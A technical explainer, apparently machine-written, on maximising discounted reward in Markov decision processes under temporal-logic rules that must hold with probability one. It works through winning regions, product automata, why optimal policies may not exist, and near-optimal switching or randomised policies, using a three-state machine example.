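# Maximising discounted reward under a logical rule that must hold with probability one

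## What does it mean to maximise reward under a rule that must hold with probability one?

In many planning problems, an agent must make some quantity, such as output or fuel saved, as large as possible while meeting a condition that has to hold however large the quantity gets. For example, an aircraft must keep its distance from the leader of its formation, or a robot must get back to its charger again and again. Computer scientists model the quantity as a reward that the agent collects step by step, and the condition as a rule, written in a formal language, about the whole course of events. The problem is then to find how much reward the agent can earn, with later reward counting for less, if it acts only in ways that satisfy the rule with probability one.

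The problem lies between reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and formal verification, the mathematical study of whether a system meets its specification. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) count combining formal correctness with good performance among the core challenges in designing autonomous physical systems.

### The model and an example

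The standard model of an agent acting under uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a start state, the actions available in each state, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions that the process can produce.

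The running example is a machine with three states. In W the agent is at work, in C it is at an inspection station, and in X the machine has broken for good. The agent starts in W.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | work | 1 | W |
| W | go | 0 | C |
| W | rush | 3 | W with probability 0.9, X with probability q = 0.1 |
| C | return | 0 | W |
| X | (none that matters) | 0 | X |

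Every rush earns a reward of 3, including the one that breaks the machine. The rule is to visit C infinitely often, and the discount factor γ, which sets how fast later reward loses weight, is 0.9. The rule and the reward conflict because a trip to C takes two steps and earns no reward, and because the action with the highest immediate reward can lead to a state from which the agent never reaches C again.

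A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history. It is deterministic if it always specifies a single action, and randomised if it sometimes specifies a probability distribution from which the agent draws an action. It is stationary if the choice depends only on the current state. "Always work" is deterministic and stationary. "Work nine times, go, return, and start again" is also deterministic, but it needs a counter because the agent must sometimes work and sometimes leave at W. A policy has finite memory if it needs to store only a bounded amount of information about the history. "At W, go with probability 0.1 and otherwise work" needs a source of randomness but no memory.

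The value of a policy σ is its expected discounted reward,

V(σ) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward function, and the expectation runs over the chance events and the policy's own random draws. Because γ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the infinite sum converges. "Always work" has the value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Repeating "work, go, return" earns 1 on every third step only, which comes to 1/(1 − 0.9³), or about 3.69. A reward of 1 at step 50 adds roughly 0.005 to the total.

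Without a rule, every finite MDP has a single deterministic, stationary policy that maximises discounted reward from every start state. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024) recall this classical result in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*.

### Rules about infinite runs

The usual language for such rules is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic. G φ means that φ holds at every step from now on, F φ that φ holds at some step, now or later. φ U ψ, read "φ until ψ", means that ψ holds at some step and φ at every step before it. Three short formulas about the machine show the main types of rule:

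- Safety: G ¬X, "never break the machine".
- Reachability: F C, "get to the inspection station at least once".
- Recurrence: G F C, "at every step, a visit to C still lies ahead". A run satisfies this exactly when it visits C infinitely often. Zeitler and colleagues call such rules fairness properties.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalised Leslie Lamport's earlier distinction between requirements that something bad must not happen and requirements that something good must happen. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy the rule. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the rule. The paper also proved that every property of infinite sequences is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a rule P, the safety property is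 the smallest one that contains P. It may include runs that break P even though each of their finite beginnings has some continuation that satisfies P. The liveness property excludes only these runs. "φ until ψ" divides into the safety property "φ does not fail before ψ has occurred" and the liveness property "ψ occurs eventually".

By this definition the machine's rule is pure liveness, since any finite string of Ws, Cs and Xs can be continued with infinitely many more Cs. But the definition covers every sequence that one could write down, and an MDP cannot produce them all. Once the machine is in X, it never gets to C. A single event can therefore make the rule impossible to satisfy, even though the rule has no safety part of its own. If the machine stays out of X, no finite record can settle whether the rule holds. For example, an observer who has watched the agent work for a million steps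 has not yet witnessed a violation.

The requirement to visit some set of target states infinitely often is called a Büchi condition, and it can express far more rules than it seems to. LTL formulas belong to a larger class, the ω-regular properties, which a finite automaton can recognise as it reads an infinite sequence. For example, an automaton with two states can track the rule "every request is eventually served". A request puts the automaton into "pending", service puts it back into "nothing pending", and the rule holds exactly when the automaton is in "nothing pending" infinitely often.

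Running such an automaton alongside the MDP yields a larger MDP, called the product. Each of its states pairs the agent's state with the automaton's, so the current state records progress on the rule. Rewards carry over unchanged, and the rule becomes a Büchi condition, however complicated its formula. A stationary policy on the product corresponds to a finite-memory policy on the original MDP, with the automaton's state as the memory. This construction is unnecessary for the machine, because "visit C infinitely often" is already a Büchi condition.

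No deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise "from some moment on, never rush again", because it would have to detect when the last rush has occurred. An automaton that can guess that moment handles the rule, but a policy cannot base its guesses on future chance events, and careless use of guessing gives wrong probabilities. Zeitler and colleagues therefore require limit-deterministic automata, which may guess at first but behave deterministically from some point on. In the product, the policy makes the guess as one of its choices. Other papers instead use a parity condition, in which each state has a number and the largest number that occurs infinitely often must be even. A Büchi condition is the special case with only the numbers 1 and 2, where the target states have the number 2.

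### The problem and its neighbours

Given an MDP, a reward function, a discount factor and a rule, the task is to find

sup { V(σ) : σ satisfies the rule with probability one },

the least upper bound of the reward attainable under the rule. Zeitler and colleagues define the problem through this number, and not through a best policy, because there may be no best policy. If no policy satisfies the rule with probability one, the supremum is minus infinity by convention.

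A policy that breaks the rule with even a one-in-a-billion probability is excluded, however much reward it collects. The remaining policies are compared only by reward, so a policy gains nothing by visiting C often if visiting it rarely yields more reward. A designer who wants an inspection every hundred steps has to write that into the rule.

Wen and Topcu (2015), in *Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Rabin Games with Discounted Reward*, posed the problem earlier and more generally, for games in which an adversary chooses the moves in some states. An MDP is such a game without the adversary. They treat the rule as a description of the task and the reward as a measure of how well the agent carries it out. They want a policy to be near-optimal from every state, whereas Zeitler and colleagues count reward from the start state only.

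An example from the paper shows why this matters. The system starts in a waiting state and moves to a second state with probability 0.001 at each step. It can collect a reward of 1 for each step it stays in the second state, but the rule requires it to keep returning to the waiting state. With γ = 0.9, the expected reward from the start is at most about 0.09 because the wait is so long. A policy that never collects anything therefore counts as near-optimal if the tolerance is 0.1. But the same policy is clearly not near-optimal from the second state, where the expected reward can be up to 10.

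Probability one is also slightly weaker than certainty. A policy satisfies a rule surely if no possible run violates it, and almost surely if the violating runs together have probability zero. Doyen and Guha (2026), in *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*, illustrate the difference with a network that loses each message with a fixed probability p. The sender repeats the message until it arrives. The chance that the first k attempts all fail is p to the power k, which shrinks to zero as k grows. Delivery is therefore almost sure, but not sure, because an endless series of failures remains possible.

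A policy that keeps a safety rule with probability one keeps it on every run, because any violation happens within finitely many steps, and any finite series of steps that can occur under the policy has a positive probability. Sure and almost-sure satisfaction can therefore differ only over liveness. There, sure satisfaction amounts to treating chance as an opponent, and the sender on a lossy network could never succeed. A policy can also be required to satisfy one rule surely and another almost surely. Doyen and Guha point out that this combination can require infinite memory even in an MDP.

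A looser requirement sets a probability threshold below one, which lets the agent accept some risk of breaking the rule in exchange for more reward. *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (2024) combines a rule that must hold surely with several targets that the agent need only reach with at least given probabilities. In the machine example, suppose the agent rushes once and, if the machine survives, alternates between work and inspection forever. It keeps the rule with probability 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 allows this policy, but a threshold of one does not. A threshold of 0.8 would allow two rushes, since 0.9² is 0.81.

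Much research on LTL uses no separate reward. In *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning agents that follow LTL formulas, the optimal policy is the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

Most work on constraints in reinforcement learning uses no logic at all. The designer attaches a cost c(s, a), zero or positive, to undesirable steps and sets a budget d. The agent then maximises reward subject to

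E[ c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … ] ≤ d,

with the sum running over an episode of limited length, or over an infinite run with discounting. An MDP with bounds of this type is a constrained MDP.

### Why keep the rule apart from the reward?

A designer could try to do without a separate rule by rewarding the agent for output and penalising each fault. Zeitler and colleagues describe such a reward for aircraft that follow a leader. It combines staying close, keeping a safe separation and saving fuel in one weighted sum. Finding the weights takes computationally heavy tuning, even though the hard requirements are usually easy to list.

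Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly tuning penalty weights gets harder as requirements are added, in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. If a penalty weight is too low, the agent ignores the requirement, and if it is too high, the agent neglects the goal. They tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a new agent for every combination. When the marker was the only requirement, agents met it at every weight, and many also did well at the task. With the lava requirement added, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and did well at the task. With all three requirements, none of the 343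 combinations did.

A finer search or an expert's guess might have found a good combination of weights, as Roy and colleagues concede in part. Their requirements were also stated as frequencies, and their remedy was a constrained MDP. The experiment is therefore evidence against setting weights by hand, but it offers little evidence about rules that must hold with probability one.

Hand-tuning was common practice at the time. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight publications for which the researchers had explained how they designed their reward functions. All eight teams had adjusted weights or terms by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. Language models now do much of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, examines the resulting policy, and revises the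 function. Most of these functions are still weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients.

Although automation has made the search for weights easier, a high score did not ensure the intended behaviour either. On two humanoid-robot tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 learned policies got more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people judged naturalness, so that evidence is limited, but the force was measured.

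A bound on expected cost removes the need for hand-set weights, but it constrains only the average. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example in which 90 of 100 episodes cost nothing and the other 10 cost 100 each. The mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten costs four times the budget. *SteinGate* (2026) makes the same point about rare catastrophes, which many safe runs can offset in the average. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions.

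Tetteh and Fleming also tested trained agents, in nine pairings of a standard algorithm with a simulated navigation task. Across the pairings, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine, however, the agents also exceeded the budget on average, so those results mostly show that training failed to meet even the weaker constraint. The ninth pairing supports the argument better, because its mean cost was 19, within the budget of 25, while the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

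For safety rules, a limit on expected cost can in theory ensure that the rule holds with probability one. If costs are never negative and the budget is exactly zero, keeping the expected cost within budget means that with probability one no cost ever arises. With any larger budget, it is difficult to work out which threshold guarantees that the agent never enters an unsafe state, as Zeitler and colleagues describe.

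Recurrence is harder to express as a cost. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli observe in *SC2* that cumulative costs do not directly capture temporal or logical requirements. In the machine example, an agent that always works breaks the rule, but not at any particular step, because at every step it could still go to C on the next one. A cost on each step of work would apply equally to an agent that works for a while and then goes to inspection, which the rule allows.

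## From which states can the rule still be kept, and how much reward is lost by staying there?

A single rush can make the machine's rule permanently impossible to satisfy. The winning region is the set of states from which some policy satisfies the rule almost surely, which here means W and C. An agent bound by the rule must give up every action that might take it outside this region. Giving up those actions accounts for all the reward lost to the rule, at least when later reward is discounted.

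### Finding the winning region

*Average Case Analysis of the Classical Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Joglekar and Shah, 2012) describes the standard method for a Büchi condition, which works on the graph of the MDP. In this graph, arrows lead from each state to its actions and from each action to every state it can lead to.

1. Find the states from which some path leads to a target state. If all remaining states have such a path, stop. They form the winning region.
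2. Otherwise, remove the states that have no such path. Then remove every action that may lead to a removed state, and every state that has no action left, until there is nothing more to remove.
3. Return to step 1 with the smaller graph.

In the machine example, the target is C. W can reach C through "go", but X cannot reach it, so the algorithm removes X. It then removes "rush", which may lead to X. W stays because it still has "work" and "go". In the second round, W and C both have a path to C, so the algorithm stops.

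One round of removals is not always enough, because removing an action can cut off a state that depended on it. Suppose the road to the inspection station is rough and "go" breaks the machine one time in a hundred. The first round removes X, "rush" and "go". The second round removes W, because it no longer has a path to C, and this also removes "return" and C. Nothing is left. This is correct because the chance of surviving n trips is 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so no policy can make infinitely many trips.

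Every removal is necessary. If a state has no path to a target, every policy fails from there. An action that may lead to such a state therefore carries some chance of failure, and so does every policy from a state that offers only such actions. In later rounds, an agent in a state with no remaining path must either keep to the remaining actions and never reach a target, or use a removed action and risk failure.

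Every remaining state is winning, because the agent can always take the first action on a shortest path to a target. If there are n states and p is the smallest positive transition probability in the MDP, the agent reaches a target within n steps with probability at least pⁿ. If a transition takes it off the path, it is still in the region, because no remaining action leads out, and it can follow a new path from there. The probability that j attempts in a row fail is at most (1 − pⁿ)ʲ, which goes to zero as j grows. The agent therefore reaches a target almost surely, and the same argument applies again from that target.

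Each round of the algorithm removes at least one vertex, so the number of rounds is at most the number of vertices in the graph, and each round takes time proportional to the number of arrows. Some MDPs need that many rounds, but Chatterjee and colleagues proved that if all graphs are equally likely, the chance of needing more than a constant number of rounds falls exponentially with the size of the graph. There are faster methods for the worst case. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019) gives a randomised algorithm that finds all the maximal end components of an MDP in nearly linear expected time. An end component is a part of the MDP in which the agent can stay for ever and get from any state to any other. The winning region consists of the states from which the agent can almost surely reach an end component that contains a target.

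### Why the probabilities do not matter

The algorithm uses only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are, so the region is the same whether a rush breaks the machine one time in ten or one time in a billion. In the policy just described, the smallest probability p affects how long the agent must wait for success, but the agent still succeeds with probability one. Chatterjee and colleagues regard this independence from the exact probabilities as a practical advantage, since errors in estimating them cannot change the answer. Anand and colleagues also rely on it to compute a run-time safeguard for almost-sure rules from the graph alone.

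The argument needs a finite MDP, because only a finite MDP is sure to have a smallest positive probability. In an infinite example, a walker on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on moves up with probability u and otherwise down. The walker returns to 0 infinitely often with probability one if u is at most one half, but not if u is larger, even though the graph is the same in both cases.

### Rules that need an automaton

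If the rule is not already a Büchi condition, the algorithm runs on the product. The region then consists of pairs, so the same MDP state can be winning at one stage of the rule and losing at another. For example, under the rule "rush at most once", W is winning after one rush and losing after two.

A state can also lie outside the region before the rule is broken. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a cleaning robot that should always keep a person in view. In one position the robot can see the person, but the person might step into a side room and the robot could not follow fast enough. By being in that position, the robot has already taken a risk that the rule forbids.

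The product is valid only if its automaton is good for MDPs. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) defines this to mean that, in every MDP, the highest probability of acceptance in the product equals the highest probability of satisfying the rule. A deterministic automaton always qualifies, because it has only one way to read each sequence. An automaton that guesses may not qualify. The paper gives an example that accepts every sequence of a's and b's, but has to guess each symbol before reading it. The rule allows every sequence, so it holds with probability one when a fair coin produces the symbols. In the product, however, the agent has to keep guessing correctly forever, which has probability zero.

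Such an error is always conservative. If a policy wins in the product, the automaton has accepted the sequence, so the rule holds. But the product's winning region may be too small, or even empty, when policies that keep the rule exist, and the agent would then give up reward unnecessarily.

Besides deterministic automata, Hahn and colleagues list two classes that were already known to be good for MDPs. These are limit-deterministic automata that meet a few side conditions, and automata whose choices an agent can always resolve from the past alone, even against an opponent. They added another class, whose automata never have more than two options at a step. Having so few options helps a learning agent, which has to try them out, but makes little difference if the model is known, because an algorithm working backwards from the targets finds the right option anyway. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism*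 (2022) shows that a Büchi automaton is also good for MDPs if, whenever it has a choice, all the options accept the same continuations.

The product can have as many states as the number in the MDP times the number in the automaton, and the automaton can be very large. Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018) note in *One Theorem to Rule Them All* that the size of the product is often the bottleneck in verification. Part of their translation from LTL tracks what remains to be satisfied after each step. A formula with n subformulas, not counting those that join others with "and" or "or", can leave up to 2^(2ⁿ) different remainders. The limit is 256 for n = 3 and over four billion for n = 5. Allowing guesses does not avoid this growth, since Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues (2017) cite a doubly exponential lower bound for limit-deterministic automata too, in *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic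 Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata*. Methods that do without automata cannot entirely escape the worst case either, because checking an LTL formula on an MDP is complete for doubly exponential time (*Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation*, 2013).

Most rules people write, such as the two-state rule about requests, are much simpler than the worst case. *POPACheck* (2025) reports that the model checkers Storm and PRISM both use deterministic automata despite the possible blow-up in size, and that the usual defence is that simple formulas give fairly small automata. Zeitler and colleagues' polynomial-time result applies to a rule already given as a Büchi condition, so it doesn't include the time needed to translate a long formula.

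### What staying in the region costs

Wen and Topcu proved for games against an adversary that if every state is winning, the least upper bound of the reward under the rule equals the best reward without the rule. Zeitler and colleagues gave a direct proof for MDPs.

The proof combines two policies. Within the region, one policy earns the most discounted reward and ignores the rule, while another satisfies the rule almost surely from every state. Let the agent follow the first for k steps and then change to the second for good. It is still in the region when it changes, so it satisfies the rule with probability one, whatever k is. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the change costs at most

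γᵏ · r_max / (1 − γ),

which is everything the agent could have earned after step k. This bound goes to zero as k grows, so policies that keep the rule come as close as one likes to the best reward in the region. They can never exceed it, because any policy that satisfies the rule with probability one also stays in the region with probability one.

The attainable reward is therefore easy to compute by finding the winning region, deleting every action that may lead out of it, and solving what is left as an ordinary MDP with no rule. For the machine, this means deleting "rush". The best remaining policy is to work at every step, which is worth 10, so the supremum under the rule is 10. Always working breaks the rule, but an agent that works for 50 steps and then starts making inspections comes within about 0.05 of the supremum.

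If some states are losing, avoiding them can forfeit all the reward available without the rule. In an example from Wen and Topcu, the agent can move to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but from which it can no longer satisfy the rule. All other moves give no reward. The start state's optimal value is γ/(1 − γ) without the rule, or 9 when γ = 0.9, and 0 with the rule.

For the machine, let v be the value of rushing at every step from W. Each rush earns 3, and with probability 0.9 the agent is back at W one step later, so

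v = 3 + 0.9 × 0.9 × v, which gives v = 3/0.19, or about 15.8.

No other policy that keeps the rule does better, so the rule lowers the best achievable reward by 15.8 − 10 = 5.8. All of this loss comes from the ban on rushing, since the obligation to visit C again and again does not lower the reward any further.

The rule is pure liveness by Alpern and Schneider's definition, but because the machine never recovers from X, the rule also implies a safety requirement. The agent must stay in the winning region, which here means never rushing. The rest of the rule is liveness in a stronger sense, because the agent can still fulfil it almost surely after any number of steps in the region. All the lost reward comes from the safety requirement. Adding "never break the machine" as an explicit second rule would change neither the region nor the reward.

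How strict a rule sounds is therefore a poor guide to how much reward is lost by keeping it. The rule "rush only finitely often" restricts rushing directly, but it does not lower the supremum of the discounted reward. An agent that rushes for k steps and then works forever always satisfies this rule, and its value approaches 15.8 as k grows. The rule about inspections does not restrict rushing directly, but it lowers the supremum by 5.8. The two rules differ because a rush can make inspections impossible, while an agent can always stop rushing, however often it has rushed before.

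The result depends on discounting. If "return" did not exist, the agent would have to stay at C forever after its first visit. W and C would both still be winning, and the supremum of discounted reward would still be 10, since the agent could delay its visit arbitrarily long. But if the objective were average reward per step over the whole infinite run, the agent would earn 1 without the rule and 0 with it. Anand and colleagues' guarantee for average reward therefore needs a stronger assumption, that the agent can get from any state in the region to any other.

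### A high price for a small risk

The region does not depend on probabilities, so the agent must avoid an unlikely danger just as it must avoid a likely one. The loss grows as the danger becomes less likely, because the forbidden action becomes more valuable. If a rush breaks the machine with probability q, rushing for ever is worth 3/(0.1 + 0.9q), while the agent can always get 10 by working.

| Probability q that a rush breaks the machine | Best reward with no rule | Supremum under the rule | Loss |
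|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 15.8 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 0.001 | 29.7 | 10 | 19.7 |
| 0.000001 | 30.0 | 10 | 20.0 |
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Above q = 2/9, following the rule loses no reward, because rushing would not increase it. With q = 0.001, the agent gives up two thirds of the attainable reward to prevent an accident that happens once in a thousand rushes.

That comparison overstates the case a little. An agent that rushes for ever will break the machine with probability one, after a thousand rushes on average, and no one who cares about inspections would want that policy. It is fairer to compare the rule with a policy that takes a limited risk. An agent that rushes ten times and then behaves as the rule requires has about a 1% chance of breaking the machine. It can earn nearly 22.9, against at most 10 for an agent that never rushes, and many designers would accept the risk for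 that gain.

The last two rows of the table show a more serious difficulty, because the supremum under the rule jumps from 10 to 30 when q = 0 and a rush is harmless. Errors in the size of a positive probability do no damage, but the answer can change greatly depending on which events the model treats as possible. Real machines can also break during ordinary work. If the designer adds a one-in-a-billion chance of this to "work", the only policy that still satisfies the rule is to shuttle between W and C, which earns nothing. If "go" has the same chance of failure, no policy satisfies the rule. To get a useful answer, the designer has to leave remote accidents out of the model, which sets an unstated threshold for acceptable risk.

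Chatterjee and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that an explicit threshold below one is hard to choose well because the probabilities in a model already reflect simplifications. Work on randomised distributed algorithms commonly requires correctness with probability one. The argument is strong where the designer can list the possible failures but cannot reliably estimate how often they occur. The region is the same whether q is 0.1 or 0.001, so the designer can compute it without knowing which is right. A limit of 1% on the total risk, however, would allow ten rushes if q is 0.001 and none if it is 0.1.

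Whether the caution is a fault therefore depends on what the rule is for. If no amount of output would make up for losing the machine, the loss of 19.7 follows from a requirement that the designer meant, and a rule that relaxed as q fell would be the wrong rule. If the designer would accept some risk for more output, the rule does not match what they want, and no method of solving the problem can fix that. Jiang and colleagues tested a formula that was only rough advice. An agent that had to obey it at every step failed to learn the best policy, while an agent that received extra reward for following it succeeded. For requirements between these extremes, a designer can bound the probability of a violation instead, as in *RECREG* (2026), where the agent maximises reward while keeping its probability of staying safe above a given threshold.

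## Is there a best policy?

In the machine example, "always work" earns the supremum of 10 but breaks the rule. Whether another policy can earn 10 and keep the rule depends on the kind of rule.

### Safety rules have a best policy, but recurrence rules may not

Suppose the only rule were "never break the machine". If the agent cannot choose "rush", no policy can violate this rule, so the agent can choose whichever policy earns the most. The classical result for MDPs without a rule then applies, so some deterministic, stationary policy is optimal, in this case "always work". Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an aircraft should switch between an experimental controller and a trusted one. They proved that, for safety rules in general, some deterministic, stationary policy does as well as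 any other, even those that use randomness and the whole history.

The actual rule requires visits to C, and each visit costs reward. A trip takes two steps that could have earned 1 each. If the agent sets out at step t, it loses

0.9ᵗ + 0.9ᵗ⁺¹ = 1.9 × 0.9ᵗ

compared with working throughout. An agent that keeps the rule must set out for the first time at some finite step, and the loss is positive whichever step that is. Every policy that keeps the rule is therefore worth less than 10. Setting out later makes the loss smaller, but there is no latest step at which to set out, so no policy is best.

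The same thing can happen when the agent has to do something only once. In an example from Zeitler and colleagues, the agent chooses at the start state between a paying state and a goal. The paying state gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the start. The goal gives nothing, and the agent can never leave it. The rule is to reach the goal. Going back and forth to the paying state forever is worth γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²), or about 4.74 when γ = 0.9. An agent that collects the reward k times and then heads for the goal gets

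γ(1 − γ²ᵏ)/(1 − γ²),

which is 0.9 for k = 1, about 4.16 for k = 10, and within 0.0002 of the supremum for k = 50. It never equals the supremum. A deterministic, stationary policy does much worse, because it must always make the same choice at the start. If it always chooses the paying state, it breaks the rule, and if it always chooses the goal, it earns nothing.

Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) gave an early example of this kind in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*. The agent earns 10 at every step in one state but must eventually leave it. No policy is optimal, even with infinite memory, because the agent has to leave at some step and would have earned more by leaving later. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu concluded instead that an optimal policy needs infinite memory. Wen and Topcu prove that whenever an optimal policy exists, there is one that needs no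 memory, although they also write in the abstract of the same paper that optimal policies may need infinite memory.

In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward approached its maximum as a robot was allowed more moves between required visits. The robot shares a three-by-three grid with a second robot that works against it, and the two take turns moving. The first robot must avoid collisions and visit one of two corner cells again and again, and it earns 1 whenever the two robots stand diagonally to each other. With γ = 0.9, its discounted reward can never exceed 10. The researchers used a counter to limit the moves between corner visits and trained an agent under each limit. The best reward was 8.09 with a limit of 4, 9.46 with a limit of 10, and 9.86 with a limit of 20. Training time also rose with the limit, from about 10 seconds to 276.

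Each part of the problem has a best policy on its own. Some deterministic, stationary policy earns the most reward, and some deterministic, stationary policy on the product has the highest probability of satisfying the rule. Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* that constrained MDPs with budgets on discounted cost also always have an optimal policy.

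The difference arises because policies that keep the rule can have a limit that breaks it. Suppose the agent goes to C with probability δ each time it is at W, and otherwise works. As δ shrinks to zero, the value rises smoothly to 10, but the probability of keeping the rule is 1 for every positive δ and 0 at δ = 0. This cannot happen with a budget on discounted cost, because the expected cost also changes smoothly with the policy, so a limit of policies within the budget is within it too. It cannot happen with a safety rule either, because if every policy in a sequence avoids "rush", so does the limit.

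### Testing whether an optimum exists

Some recurrence rules do have a best policy. Wen and Topcu give a test, which for an MDP works as follows:

1. Find the winning region and delete every action that may lead out of it.
2. For each remaining state s, compute V*(s), the most discounted reward that the agent can earn from s if it ignores the rule.
3. In each state, keep only the actions that achieve this value, meaning those for which the immediate reward plus γ times the expected V* of the next state equals V*(s).
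4. Find the winning region of what is left. An optimal policy exists exactly when this region contains the start state.

The test relies on the earlier result that the supremum under the rule equals V*, so a policy that is optimal under the rule must earn V*. To do this, it must never take an action that falls short. If the agent takes such an action at step t with positive probability, it loses reward that it cannot recover later. The optimal policies that keep the rule are therefore exactly the policies that still win in step 4. Wherever the agent can win, it can do so with a deterministic, stationary policy, so an optimum never needs memory.

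For the machine, V*(W) = 10 and V*(C) = 9. At W, "work" gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, but "go" gives only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so making a single trip immediately yields 1.9 less. The test therefore deletes "go", which leaves W with no path to C. W is then no longer winning, so no optimum exists.

Now suppose the agent also earned a reward x on each return from C. "Go" would then match "work" when 0.9x + 8.1 = 10, which gives x ≈ 2.11. There is no optimum if x is lower than this, but if x is higher, the agent does best to go to C at every opportunity, which also keeps the rule. At exactly the threshold, both actions are optimal, so the agent can work for any number of steps between visits without losing reward. An optimum exists only when the agent can meet its recurring obligations without giving up any reward.

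Whether an optimal policy exists can also depend on the discount factor. In an example from Savas and colleagues, the agent must reach a target with probability one at the lowest discounted cost. Moving to the target costs 1, and waiting costs nothing. The greatest lower bound of the cost is zero, but any policy that reaches the target costs more. They add that even if each step of waiting costs 0.1, there may be no optimal policy when the agent discounts the future heavily enough. Waiting forever then costs 0.1/(1 − γ), which is less than 1 whenever γ is below 0.9, so the agent can always lower its cost by waiting longer before it moves. When γ is 0.9 or more, moving at once is optimal.

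Their version of the test also covers targets that the agent cannot reach with certainty. It first keeps only the actions that preserve the highest attainable probability of reaching the target. From these it keeps the ones that minimise discounted cost, then checks whether the same probability is still attainable. Each step is a graph search or a linear program, so the test runs in polynomial time.

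### Coming close by counting steps

If there is no optimum, the agent can fall back on the switching policy from the earlier proof, which pursues reward for k steps before it turns to the rule. If R_max is the largest reward for a single step, keeping the loss below ε requires

γᵏ · R_max/(1 − γ) < ε.

Taking logarithms and dividing by log γ, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

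k > log(ε(1 − γ)/R_max) / log γ.

Wen and Topcu prove that this length is enough in games against an adversary as well.

In the machine example, R_max is 1 because the agent may not rush. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives log 0.01 / log 0.9 ≈ 43.7, so 44 steps are enough. If the agent works for 44 steps and then shuttles between W and C forever, it earns 10 × (1 − 0.9⁴⁴), or about 9.903. Switching after 43 steps would earn about 9.892, slightly below the target. The formula is exact here because the agent earns nothing once it starts shuttling. A designer who forgot to delete "rush" before reading off R_max would use 3 and get 55 steps, which is more than necessary but harmless.

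When γ = 0.9, each tenfold reduction in ε adds only about 22 steps. The discount factor has a larger effect on the number of steps, and with γ = 0.99 the same ε requires 688. The agent has to store the count, so its memory grows with k. Wen and Topcu see this as a reason to prefer policies without memory. Another reason is that the switching policy is near-optimal only when measured from the start of the run.

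### Coming close without memory

An agent that goes to C with probability δ whenever it is at W needs no counter. With probability 1 − δ it earns 1 and is back at W one step later. With probability δ it earns nothing and is back two steps later. Its value V from W therefore satisfies

V = (1 − δ)(1 + 0.9V) + δ × 0.81V,

which gives V = (1 − δ)/(0.1 + 0.09δ).

The value stays within 0.1 of the supremum as long as δ is at most about 0.0053. When δ equals that limit, the agent sets out for C about once in every 189 decisions at W. It still satisfies the rule with probability one, because the chance that it chooses "work" n times in a row is (1 − δ)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

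Wen and Topcu give a general bound on how often a stationary policy may depart from the reward-optimal actions. If the total probability of all other actions is at most

p = ε(1 − γ)² / (R_max − ε(1 − γ)γ)

in every state, the policy is ε-optimal. The bound assumes the worst, that a single departure forfeits all reward from then on. For the machine this gives p ≈ 0.001, about a fifth of what the agent can really afford. The difference arises because a trip to C costs 1.9 and not the full 10.

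Wen and Topcu prove that whether a stationary policy satisfies the rule depends only on which actions have positive probability, not on how large those probabilities are. A designer can therefore choose a set of actions that satisfies the rule, then make the probabilities of the unprofitable ones small enough to meet the reward target.

Savas and colleagues use this idea when the goal is to reach a target. They start from the lowest-cost policy and give a small probability to every other action that does not reduce the chance of success. The same construction works for a Büchi condition. If the agent gives positive probability to every action that keeps it in the winning region, it always has some chance of following a path to a target state, so it reaches target states infinitely often with probability one.

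### Turning any policy into a stationary one

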